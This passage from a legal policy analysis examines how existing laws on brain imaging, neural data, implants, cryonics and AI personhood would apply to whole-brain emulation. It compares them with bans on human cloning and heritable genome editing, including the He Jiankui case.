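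*Enjeux éthiques de la neuroimagerie fonctionnelle*, a February 2012 opinion by the national ethics committee (CCNE), explained why this was risky. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of neurons by a few seconds. It cannot show whether the neurons were exciting or inhibiting others, and the signal is so weak that researchers repeat each task and often average the results over many people. The image therefore reveals little about the individual a court has to judge. The opinion also cited a 2008 case in Pune, India, in which a court convicted a 24-year-old woman of poisoning her former fiancé, despite her continued denials, partly because an electrical brain test supposedly showed that she recognised details of the crime.

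A government policy unit, the Centre d'analyse stratégique, then proposed that the justice ministry issue a circular ruling out functional imaging as evidence. Vialatte asked the ministry in October 2012 what it would do about this (*Question écrite n° 8578*), and Louwagie asked again a year later (*Question écrite n° 43273*). The ministry gave both members of the Assembly almost the same answer, saying that scans could help to show a victim's injuries, that the parties could contest an expert's methods at the hearing, and that the health minister's rules of good practice could serve as a guide. Those rules concerned scans made for medical purposes, so judges would have been relying on a standard written for doctors.

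OPECST asked for a ban on functional imaging in court in October 2018, and the government put one into its bioethics bill of July 2019. The clause then changed repeatedly:

- In September 2019 Eliaou (2019), in *Amendement n° 2494*, replaced the words "functional brain imaging" with a list of techniques that the government would set by decree.
- The Senate altered the clause, and in June 2020 Eliaou, Mbaye and colleagues (2020), in *Amendement n° 437*, reinstated the restriction on courts and widened the whole article to cover the "exploration" of brain activity as well as imaging.
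- In July 2020 Eliaou (2020), in *Amendement n° 2201*, removed the wider wording and the list. The list risked being unconstitutional, because the government has no power to limit by decree the evidence available to judges.
- The Senate removed the clause at its second reading. A joint committee of the two chambers met, the bill went back to the Assembly, and in May 2021 Berta (2021), in *Amendement n° 873*, restored the ban, citing the risk of lie detection.

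The law passed on August 2, 2021, more than nine years after the ethics committee's opinion. The delay had little to do with public controversy over brain imaging. At the Assembly's first reading, members proposed seven amendments to the article on brain imaging, compared with 486 to the article on assisted reproduction for same-sex couples.

Opponents of the change had a reasonable case. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, had strong reservations about excluding functional imaging completely and suggested restricting it to certain purposes instead. Desmoulin-Canselier pointed out that the ban would rule out examinations like those doctors had used to assess how conscious Vincent Lambert, a severely brain-injured man who could not express his wishes, was. She proposed asking judges which uses they needed and permitting those until the next revision.

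### Techniques, data and penalties

The article regulates the act of scanning but barely covers the resulting images. Desmoulin-Canselier considers this a basic confusion, because legislators were worried about how people would interpret the images. In the overwhelming majority of French court cases that involve brain images, a hospital had already made the images for treatment. The patient agreed to a medical scan, and any later consent to its use in court comes too late to count as "prior". In disputes over wills, the person scanned may be dead and unable to consent. A strict reading of the article might make much of this evidence unlawful, while a loose reading leaves the most common use of brain images in court largely unregulated.

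The 2019 bill's clause on insurance had the opposite defect. It would have stopped insurers from using data from brain recordings. Desmoulin-Canselier saw good reason to stop an insurer from demanding a scan, but less reason to stop it from asking about an illness that a scan had already confirmed. French law makes that distinction for genetic tests, and bars insurers only from using those that predict an illness or reveal a predisposition to one.

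She also suspects that the law lends authority to the images its drafters distrusted. Before 2011 it was far from obvious that brain scans belonged in court, and Parliament endorsed them by listing court examinations among the permitted uses. But her study of civil cases from 2007 to 2016 found that although the use of brain images, mostly ordinary anatomical scans, was growing, judges weighed them with the other evidence and showed no special fascination with them. In 2022 the head of a court in Lyon said that French courts still used brain imaging very little, according to IERDJ's *Droit et neurosciences* (2023), the proceedings of a conference on neuroscience and law. The risk of giving unintended approval may be greater for emulation. If a ban exempted "research" by name, laboratories and investors could cite the exemption as official endorsement.

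Article 16-14 also sets no fine or other specific penalty to deter companies, though someone scanned unlawfully could presumably still sue for damages. The same 2011 law did create a fine for genetic testing, which is €3,750 for anyone who seeks a test outside the legal conditions, according to the extracts on mafr.fr. That fine has not ended the trade in home DNA tests, which France prohibits. Entrevue's *Tests ADN grand public* reports an official advisory council's estimate that 100,000 to 200,000 people living in France order them from foreign companies each year. Two thirds of a citizens' panel have now recommended legalising the tests for people who want to trace their origins.

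There seems to be no publicly known case of French authorities acting against a company under Article 16-14, and neuromarketing firms appear to have said little in public about how they responded to it. Even after the law passed, two parliamentary rapporteurs argued that testing advertising campaigns with MRI "should be banned", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *il y urgence informer et former les citoyens*, although the law's list of permitted uses already excluded marketing. The ethics committee's 2012 opinion quotes the article in full but leaves open whether private bodies may carry out such scans outside care and research.

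Meanwhile, the market has grown. Hetzel (2022), in *Neurotechnology*, a briefing for OPECST, described massive investment in research aimed mainly at non-medical uses "despite a restrictive legal framework". Companies were selling devices meant to improve concentration, relaxation or sleep, often without proof that they worked. Many consumer devices use EEG, and it is unclear whether EEG counts as "imaging" under the article. Desmoulin-Canselier classes it as functional imaging, but the note explaining the July 2020 amendment mentions only functional MRI, and the Assembly had just dropped wording that would have settled the question. The law is therefore less clear about headsets that anyone can buy than about MRI, which needs a large and expensive machine.

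### The power to ban devices by decree

In 2021 Parliament also gave the government a quicker way to act. Under Article L1151-4 of the Public Health Code, it can ban by decree any procedure, technique or equipment that alters brain activity and poses, or is suspected of posing, a serious danger to human health (French Business Law, *Article L1151-4 of the French Public Health Code*). The government must first ask the Haute Autorité de santé, the national health authority, for its opinion, and must follow the same procedure to lift a ban.

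It is unclear whether any government has used this power. Parliament's office published a review of the 2021 law in July 2026. The summary of that review in Vidal's *L'IA et les neurotechnologies, deux sujets en plein essor* (2026) mentions no decree, but a short press account could easily have omitted one.

The power would not cover brain emulation, because a microscope does not alter the activity of a dead brain, and software running on a computer poses no direct danger to anyone's health in the sense meant in the article. But a similar power could suit a technology that nobody has built yet, because ministers could act on suspicion, without waiting for proof of harm or for both chambers of Parliament to agree on a definition. A later government could also lift the ban without a parliamentary vote, though, so an emulation industry would need to persuade only a few ministers.

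### The revision due in 2028

The next revision of the law has begun. The ethics committee opened a national consultation on January 21, 2026 and was to publish its own opinion in mid-November, according to Viva Magazine's *Bioéthique* (2026). Parliament is expected to take up the law after the 2027 presidential election, with the revision planned for 2028. The consultation included about 120 national hearings and 300 regional debates. Vidal's *Procréation, tests génétiques... L'heure de la synthèse des Etats généraux* (2026) reports that participants' discussion of neurotechnology was mostly about how to keep it from being used to control people, make them conform or violate their mental integrity. The committee's summary of the debates, published on July 6, makes no recommendations.

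OPECST's review goes further. Its 82 recommendations include a ban on invasive neurotechnology, such as brain implants, outside medicine and research. For minors, it recommends banning all neurotechnology outside those fields until scientists know more about the long-term effects. It also recommends that the law recognise neural data as sensitive personal data. OPECST found growing use of neurotechnology at work and in education, entertainment and wellness, and considered some of these uses worrying and still poorly regulated.

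That assessment is discouraging after fifteen years of a law meant to limit brain imaging to medicine, research and the courts. Some of the assessment concerns implants and stimulation, which Article 16-14 never covered. Parliament kept the closed list through a full revision and narrowed one of its permissions, and the new proposals would add restrictions. But no large industry has yet fought to repeal the list, and its survival does not show that companies obey it.

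### Whether the law would cover a dead person's brain

Article 16-14 is more naturally read as protecting living people and not covering preserved brains. It describes someone who undergoes an examination, receives an explanation and can withdraw consent at any time, which a dead person cannot do. A donor could sign a consent form while alive, naming emulation as the purpose, but nobody could withdraw that consent after the donor died. A court could still apply the article to nanoscale scanning, because an electron micrograph of brain tissue is a brain image.

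French law regulates some research on the dead. Researchers who want to study a brain-dead person need that person's consent, either given while alive or reported by the family, according to French Business Law's *Article L1121-14 of the French Public Health Code*. This rule might apply to a team that began preserving a brain at that stage, but it would not prevent the team from scanning the brain for emulation with consent.

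If a court applied Article 16-14 to preserved brains, the research exemption would still allow almost all the work that leads to a first emulation. The article does not define research, and it does not limit how much tissue a laboratory may image, the resolution it may use, or what it may do with the results. The first scan of a whole human brain would be scientific research by any ordinary definition, even if a company paid for it.

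Other rules apply to research on living people. The ethics committee notes that functional MRI studies need an ethics board's approval, informed consent, a right to withdraw and anonymous handling of data. These rules protect participants, so if regulators extended them to brain donors, a board would check that the donor had agreed but would have no particular reason to ask whether anyone should build an emulation. Anonymity would also do little to protect a donor whose scan was detailed enough to preserve their memories.

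The closed list would matter more later, when a company wanted to sell emulation as a routine service to people who hoped to survive death, because that would be neither medicine nor research in the usual sense. The company could try to describe its customers as trial participants, or it could ship their preserved brains to a country with no such law, much as French customers now post their saliva to foreign DNA-testing firms.

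The confusion between techniques and data would matter most after the scan, because all the later steps involve working on files, and Article 16-14 governs only the making of images. Even if a French court found that a company had scanned a brain unlawfully, the article would give the court no clear ground to stop the company from running the emulation or selling copies.

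## Present law on neural data, brain implants and preserved brains

French law restricts the act of scanning but places few limits on the resulting images. Chile and several American states instead regulate neural data, the information recorded from a person's nervous system, and leave companies free to build and sell the recording equipment. Legislators wrote these laws with consumer headsets in mind. None of the statutes discussed below mentions emulation, so they could affect it only where their general wording covers it.

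### Neural data in Chile and the American states

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, calls Chile the first country to recognise a right to neural privacy. The amendment bans no technique and sets no penalty, but the Supreme Court relied on it in an August 2023 ruling against the American company Emotiv. Emotiv had sold an EEG headset to Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, and stored his recordings on its servers. The court did not fine Emotiv, but it ordered the company to delete the recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

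In the United States, Colorado passed the first neural-data law in 2024. California followed within months, and Connecticut and Montana followed in 2025. All four states amended existing privacy laws, and none of the amendments bans any method of recording the brain.

| State | In force | Main duty of a company | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Obtain consent before processing the data, and refresh it every 24 months | $20,000 per violation |
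| California | January 2025 | Limit certain uses if the person objects | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving a child under 16 |
| Montana | October 2025 | Obtain separate consents for uses such as research, marketing and sale | $2,500 per violation, plus actual damages |
| Connecticut | July 2026 (most provisions) | Obtain consent before processing the data | $5,000 per wilful violation |

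California's figures come from the law firm Orrick (2024), which notes that the state adjusts them for inflation every two years. Colorado treats a breach of its privacy act as a deceptive trade practice, according to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General announced that the state had raised the maximum penalty for such practices from $2,000 to $20,000 and removed a $500,000 cap on related violations.

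These penalties are better suited to companies with many customers, because the total grows with the number of people wronged. An emulation project might wrong only one person. Even if the scan cost only $4 billion, the low estimate for a human brain, Colorado's maximum penalty for one violation would be 1/200,000 of that cost. A prosecutor could try to count many violations against the same person, but would need a very large number to deter anyone who could afford the scan.

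The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) also bars companies from storing residents' data in any country under American sanctions or designated a foreign adversary by the federal government. Storage anywhere else abroad requires the resident's consent. Companies also need express consent before they give the data to an insurer or the person's employer, but the penalty for breaking that rule is weaker. Montana Code Annotated's *30-23-106. Enforcement* (2023) applies the $2,500 penalty to violations of the section on consent and storage. Disclosure to an insurer falls under the next section, for which the attorney general could recover only actual damages and the cost of the case.

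Montana's law may apply to very few companies. Its drafters added neural data to a genetic privacy law but kept the old definition of the organisations covered, which includes only those that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Victory (2025) suggests in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that this may have been an oversight. If courts read the definition literally, the strictest neural-data law in the country would not cover headset makers or brain-scanning companies that handle no genetic data.

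Two more states acted in 2026. Vermont's governor signed a law on May 18 that recognises six neurological rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". The enacted text of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) contains no prohibition or penalty and defines none of these terms. The version that first passed the House defined "consciousness bypass" as using electrical or optical stimuli to manipulate someone's brain activity without their awareness. In February, Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed the bill, along with two in Illinois, among those that would let individuals sue. The legislature dropped both the definition and the right to sue, and asked an advisory council to recommend definitions and protections by January 2027.

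Delaware went further. On September 2 its governor signed amendments that add neural data to the state's list of sensitive data and take effect in January 2027, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026). Consumer Reports, which supported the bill, says it bans selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. A company whose customers asked it to emulate them could probably meet that test.

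### The federal bill and UNESCO's Recommendation

Congress has not passed a neural-data law. U.S. Congress' *MIND Act of 2025* (2025), which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would mainly order a study, although the senators' announcement presents it as establishing a federal standard (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*). The Federal Trade Commission would have a year and $10 million to report on what powers the government needs. The bill's only prohibition would bar federal agencies from buying or operating neurotechnology in ways that conflict with guidance the White House would write later. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*.

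Two items on the commission's list of topics come closer to emulation than anything in the state laws. In its report, the commission would have to recommend "standards for computational models of the brain" and consider separate consent for using people's neural data to develop or run such models. The senators were probably thinking of AI systems that decode or predict brain activity, but an emulation is also a computational model of a brain. If Congress passed the bill, the commission could therefore raise emulation without new instructions.

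UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It does not bind governments, so it bans no technique or use. Its negotiators also failed to agree on whether healthy people should use neurotechnology to enhance themselves, according to Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*. Emulating a healthy brain would not be medical treatment either, so countries that cannot agree on headsets and implants for healthy people seem unlikely to agree soon on emulating them.

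### Why a connectome may not count as neural data

Colorado, California and Connecticut all define neural data as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system, and the MIND Act would do the same. A preserved brain has no activity, and an electron microscope records its structure. On an ordinary reading, the definition would therefore exclude a complete map of someone's synapses, even though it would cover a night's data from a sleep-tracking headband.

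Colorado comes closest to closing this gap. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) also protects "biological data", which includes information about a person's neural "properties, compositions, or activities". "Compositions" could well include the brain's wiring. But the category covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. A laboratory that had scanned a donor's brain would already know whose it was, so it would probably not use the scan for identification either.

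Montana's definition is looser and includes "data associated with neural activity". A prosecutor could argue that a map of synapses is associated with the signals that once crossed them, but would first have to show that the laboratory was an organisation the law covers.

As under French law, a dead donor cannot object to a use of the data or have it deleted. Montana defines a consumer as an individual resident of the state, which probably excludes the dead. A legislature could fix both problems in a sentence or two by adding brain structure to the definition of neural data and letting an executor exercise the donor's rights. The law would still only require consent, which most people who want to be emulated would give.

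The laws apply more directly to the functional model, because researchers build it partly from recordings of living brains. But the human recordings come from clinical settings, and Mathews reports that Colorado, California and Connecticut generally exempt data covered by HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. In Montana, someone who joins a clinical trial can be asked to give up the right to inspect the data or have it destroyed. The functional model will mostly depend on recordings from mice and fish, which are not personal data.

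A second Californian law of 2024 might apply to a finished emulation. IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI* explains that Assembly Bill 1008 extended the meaning of personal information to abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". An emulation that remembered its original's life could do that. Many of its memories would concern living people, such as a former spouse or a colleague, who might claim rights over that information. It is unclear how a company would honour a request to delete someone from an emulation's memory, which the law's drafters had no reason to consider.

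### Implants and export controls

Bublitz and colleagues want governments to restrict brain implants before they become a consumer product. The companies Neuralink and Synchron are testing implants that let people with disabilities control computers, and Neuralink, which has raised more than $1 billion, intends eventually to offer them to the general population. The paper proposes three measures:

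- Regulators should require a Mental Impact Assessment, which would test a device for harmful effects on thought, mood and behaviour under realistic conditions before anyone could sell it.
- Until that assessment exists, governments should impose a moratorium on marketing implants for non-medical use.
- Governments should ban non-medical implants for children.

The moratorium would end when certain conditions were met, not on a set date. Researchers would have to develop and test the assessment, which the paper predicts would take years, and better understand how implants affect minds and society. Regulators would need effective institutions. Someone would also have to resolve the remaining ethical questions, such as whether a manufacturer can own a device that has become part of someone's body. Unlike Metzinger's moratorium, this one could not lapse just as the product became practical.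 But people may never agree that an ethical question is resolved, and the paper doesn't specify who would decide. A government under pressure from industry could announce that the conditions had been met.

Bublitz and colleagues' case for acting now resembles the window argument. They argue that restrictions face "immense hurdles" once millions of people own a device, and they point to smartphones, which spread long before anyone understood their effects on attention. They concede that a product requiring brain surgery would not spread in the same way and that moratoria have a mixed record. Their case depends partly on the lack of any pressing need for non-medical implants. That argument would be harder to make about emulation, because some of its supporters hope it will save them from death.

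Such rules can restrict people they were not meant to restrict, as happened in the European Union. In 2022 the EU placed non-invasive brain stimulators without a medical purpose, such as devices that pass a weak current through the scalp, in its highest risk class for medical devices. The rule also covered stimulators used in research, and neuroscientists objected strongly. A ban on nanoscale scanning could similarly restrict connectomics unless its drafters carefully worded the exemption for research.

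Devices that only read the brain face fewer rules. Bublitz and colleagues know of no country with special rules for non-medical ones, though France's Article 16-14 is an exception. China's 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces call for strict regulation of non-medical devices but allow research on augmenting healthy people. A 2025 declaration by the Organization of American States would limit cognitive enhancement to therapeutic uses.

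Even a worldwide moratorium on consumer implants would do little to delay emulation, because it would restrict sales rather than research, and scanning a dead brain doesn't require an implant. It might slightly slow development of the functional model by removing a source of human recordings. Synchron has spoken of "population-level neural data collection" for training AI, and hospital patients alone could not supply data on that scale.

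The United States has also considered restricting exports. In October 2021 the Commerce Department asked for comments on whether brain-computer interfaces were an emerging technology that needed export controls. In September 2024 it issued a set of controls on emerging technologies that covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printing, but not brain-computer interfaces. The MIND Act would have the Federal Trade Commission assess ways of deciding whether to restrict exports of neurotechnology, so its sponsors evidently thought the question was still open in 2025.

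Controls on these interfaces would miss the equipment and materials that emulation needs most, such as light-sheet microscopes and the polymers that expand brain tissue, because they do not connect to a living brain. To restrict emulation through export law, a government would have to add high-throughput microscopes to its control list or try to control the finished software, as the United States tried to do with encryption software in the 1990s and found difficult.

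### Killing, donation and cryonics

Every present method of scanning a whole brain at the scale of synapses would kill a living person. In most legal systems, anyone who scanned a living person this way would be guilty of homicide even if the person had asked for it, because consent is generally no defence to intentional killing. A successful emulation would not help the defendant. American states generally define death as the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the brain, and a person whose brain has been filled with fixative meets both definitions, even if an emulation of that brain is running on a computer.

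Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted to be frozen before the tumour destroyed the parts of his brain that held his memories and character. He asked the California courts to bar the prosecution of the people who would help him. In 1992 a state appeals court refused, holding that he had no constitutional right to their help in dying.

California has since legalised assisted dying for some terminally ill patients. In 2018 the start-up Nectome hoped to use that law to preserve brains by pumping chemicals through patients under general anaesthesia. This reading was doubtful, because the law allows patients to take a prescribed drug themselves but does not authorise anyone to embalm them alive. In principle, though, a team could wait nearby and start preservation as soon as a doctor has declared death. In Canada, surgeons already recover organs from some patients after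 an assisted death. Homicide law would therefore delay preservation by some minutes, during which the brain begins to deteriorate, but would not prevent it.

After death, the law mostly requires the donor's consent. Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which nearly every American state has adopted in some version, people may leave their bodies for research or education as well as for transplants. England's Human Tissue Act of 2004 is stricter. Institutions need a licence to store tissue for research, and anyone who uses it without proper consent risks up to three years in prison. But the act permits research into "the functioning of the human body", which would cover a project to emulate a brain. Neither act limits how finely a laboratory may image the tissue or what it may build from the images.

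British Columbia has a law closer to a pre-emptive ban. Its Cremation, Interment and Funeral Services Act forbids selling or offering arrangements for preserving human remains by cryonics, irradiation, or any other method marketed "on the expectation of the resuscitation" of the remains. Nobody can yet revive a frozen person, so the province has banned the sale of a service before its promised result is possible. In 2015 Keegan Macintosh, who wanted to be preserved, and the Lifespan Society of British Columbia challenged the provision as unconstitutional.

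The ban applies to selling and offering, so a volunteer group could preserve its members without charge. Its last clause covers any technique sold with the same promise, so new methods don't have to be added to a list. A company selling emulation, however, could make a different promise. It could tell customers that it would destroy their remains and never resuscitate them, and that it was selling a copy of the mind. A court might still apply the ban because of the law's purpose, which seems to be protecting people from paying for a hope that no one can fulfil, but that purpose would no longer apply once emulation worked.

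### Denying legal personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. A court would have to decide whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence, since it would be software but would reproduce a natural mind. If it does, it could not own property, make contracts or sue in its own name.

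A law denying legal personhood to emulations does not ban building them. A legal person is someone who can hold rights and duties, and companies make and sell many things that have neither. Denying emulations that status would probably make building them more attractive, because a company would own the software outright and could copy, pause or delete it without anyone's permission. Recognising emulations as persons would restrict the company far more, since the laws against slavery and homicide might then apply. These statutes are therefore not a step toward the ban sought by people who worry that emulations might suffer. A state could deny personhood and still protect emulations from cruelty, as it does with animals, but it would need a separate law.

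### An emulation project under present law

Suppose a company had the money and methods to emulate a willing donor in Colorado, the state with the largest fines in the table. The donor would sign an anatomical gift for research and die of natural causes, and the company would have to wait for a declaration of death before preserving the brain. If it then imaged the whole brain at 10 nanometres, the neural-data law would probably not apply, because there would be no activity to measure. The company could base its functional model on data from animal experiments and from patients who had consented to research.

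None of the laws described here would require the company to get permission to run the emulation. The company could make a thousand copies, within any limits set by its agreement with the donor, and an heir who objected would have to sue for breach of that agreement. If an employee took the file to another country, the company could pursue him for stealing a trade secret. A privacy regulator would have no clear authority to order the stolen copy deleted, and the emulation would have no legal standing to request its deletion.

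## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

None of the laws described so far forbids building an emulation, so evidence about whether such a ban could last has to come from other technologies. Many governments have banned reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing. Reproductive cloning would give a child the same nuclear genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that forms it, before a pregnancy begins, and the child can pass the change on. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a child, but a Chinese scientist produced gene-edited children in 2018, six years after the invention of the tool that made editing easy.

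### The bans that followed Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Ian Wilmut's team had removed the nucleus from a ewe's egg, fused the egg with an udder cell from another ewe, and placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002.

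The Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998, and 19 countries signed on the first day. The protocol forbids any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the roughly two dozen countries that ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, though both ban reproductive cloning in their own laws. The maximum prison sentence is five years in Germany, ten in Britain and thirty in France. The United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree whether to forbid cloning for research as well.

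Germany and Britain had both banned forms of cloning in 1990, before anyone could clone an adult mammal. The German law forbade creating an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo or person, by any method. The British law forbade one cloning technique, replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo, and it defined an embryo as a product of fertilisation. Dolly the sheep was made by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the British act did not cover embryos made this way, which left reproductive cloning legal in Britain.

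Parliament closed the gap in under three weeks by making it a crime to place in a woman any embryo not created by fertilisation. Higher courts later overturned the judge's ruling. The gap did little harm because no British clinic was ready to clone anyone and no industry defended the practice. Legislators would find it harder to close a similar gap in a law on emulation if a company had already built a business on it.

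### Why the United Nations got a declaration instead of a treaty

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in August 2001. National bans could not stop a doctor from moving to a country without one, and several people at the time were publicly promising to clone babies. No government defended reproductive cloning, so a treaty that banned only that might have passed.

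The same laboratory procedure also makes embryos for research, from which scientists can take stem cells. The United States, Costa Rica and their allies wanted the treaty to ban making embryos for this purpose too. Many of them regarded destroying an embryo as taking a human life. They also argued that once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, no inspector could reliably stop someone from implanting one. Britain, Belgium and other countries that allowed or wanted such research would not sign a treaty against it. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and a year later the members gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a non-binding declaration.

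UN members were divided even over the declaration on human cloning. The legal committee approved a draft by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The General Assembly adopted it on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Washington Times (2005) counted another 36 members as absent, so only 44% of the 191 members voted in favour. It also reported that the United States had worked for the text behind the scenes, and that President Bush welcomed the result as a clear statement by the international community.

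According to the United Nations, the declaration asks governments to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that opposed research cloning could read this as a call for a complete ban, while one that considered the research compatible with human dignity could let it continue. The British ambassador called it "an ambiguous declaration", according to BioNews' *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*. Many Islamic countries abstained, reportedly because they had not agreed on whether the research was legitimate medicine.

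The states that held out for the wider ban thus got no binding ban on reproductive cloning either. Anyone drafting a treaty on emulation would face a similar choice. A treaty that forbade only running a human emulation would leave laboratories free to scan whole brains, and someone could later use the scans. Forbidding the scanning too would make the treaty easier to enforce, but many neuroscientists and their governments would oppose it.

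### How much of the restraint is due to law

Cloning has remained inefficient and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 fused eggs. In 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same general method, two healthy macaques named Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. Both were cloned from the cells of an aborted monkey fetus. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, two infants were born alive, but both soon died.

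| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult cells (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques, adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |

At the better of the two success rates in monkeys, producing one healthy child would take about 40 embryos and ten surrogate mothers, several of whom would probably miscarry. Most people who wanted a human clone would want a copy of a living or dead person, which would require the kind of cells that failed in the monkeys. Results have improved somewhat. In 2024 the same Shanghai group reported that it had produced a healthy cloned rhesus monkey by giving the cloned embryo placental cells from an ordinary embryo, but this was the only survivor from 113 embryos. Even if human cloning were legal, no respectable clinic would offer it to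 patients at these success rates.

Demand also seems weak. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. A clone of a dead child would be a new baby with the same genes and none of the memories. The demand for cloning in research, which had split the United Nations, shrank after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto showed how to turn ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. Still, some grieving owners pay companies about $50,000 to clone a pet dog, and a few people would probably pay for a cloned child if there were a safe method and no law against it.

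A few people claim to have tried to clone a human. Clonaid, a company set up by a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity by cloning, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never let anyone test her. In 2009 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist, said he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women without producing a lasting pregnancy. Nobody has verified either claim. If Zavos was telling the truth, the laws failed to stop him and only the low success rate prevented a birth.

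The United States offers a rough test of whether bans prevented human cloning, because many of its states have none. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over the procedure, so an American doctor could not simply go ahead, but no one is known to have cloned a child in those states or in the many countries with no law at all. This suggests danger and poor results deterred people more than the bans did. The laws probably helped indirectly by keeping skilled fertility doctors from working on the problem. In 2013 a laboratory in Oregon grew cloned human embryos to the stage at which clinics normally transfer them, and if clinics had been free to build on that, the odds of success might be better by now.

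### How CRISPR made editing cheap

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers turned into an editing tool in 2012, combines a protein that cuts DNA with a short strand of RNA that guides it to a chosen place. Earlier tools required a laboratory to engineer a new protein for each target, which could cost $5,000 or more. With CRISPR, only the guide changes, which a laboratory can order for tens of dollars. A competent graduate student can learn to use the technique.

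Fertility clinics already have the rest of the equipment, because they routinely inject sperm into eggs and can inject CRISPR at the same time. Harrington, a scientist who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that the procedure might one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle, according to KQED. The low estimate for scanning a human brain is $4 billion, which is 800,000 times the higher figure. By the window argument, the window for banning heritable editing closed years ago.

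Editing an embryo correctly is much harder. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, or the cell can repair the cut badly, and sometimes an entire chromosome disappears. CRISPR may also edit only some of the embryo's cells, a result called mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that mosaicism is hard to rule out because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look perfect while others carry dangerous errors. Base editing and prime editing, which are newer versions of CRISPR, avoid cutting both strands of the DNA and make fewer mistakes, but they do not solve the testing problem.

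### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in March 2017 through a support group for people with HIV. In each couple the man had the virus and the woman did not. Eight couples enrolled and one withdrew. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection.

The children had no medical need for the editing, since clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the child. But Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and the project offered it to them free, so some of the demand was for ordinary IVF. The consent form called the work an AIDS vaccine project.

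Investigators for Guangdong province later found that the scientist had forged an ethics approval and had other men take the blood tests in place of the fathers, so that the clinic would not detect HIV. Some of the doctors did not know that the embryos they transferred had been edited. The scientist had told several American scientists about the plan, but none made it public.

The first two edited children, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018. On November 25 *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding documents the team had posted on a Chinese register of clinical trials. The scientist then announced the births in online videos. Days later he defended the work at an international summit in Hong Kong, where he claimed that the edits made the girls resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).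 The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus, and nobody has shown that the girls are resistant. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

This became public because the scientist wanted credit and had filed public documents, not because an inspector discovered it. Someone who wanted only a healthy baby or a paying customer would have had no reason to seek credit or file anything publicly. The cloning ban's apparently perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since a cloned child would look like any other and the parents might never tell anyone.

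Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden altering the genes of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* classes China with India, Ireland and Japan as countries that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. Prosecutors therefore charged the scientist with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The ban he broke was therefore weak, and the case provides little evidence about whether the threat of prison would have stopped him.

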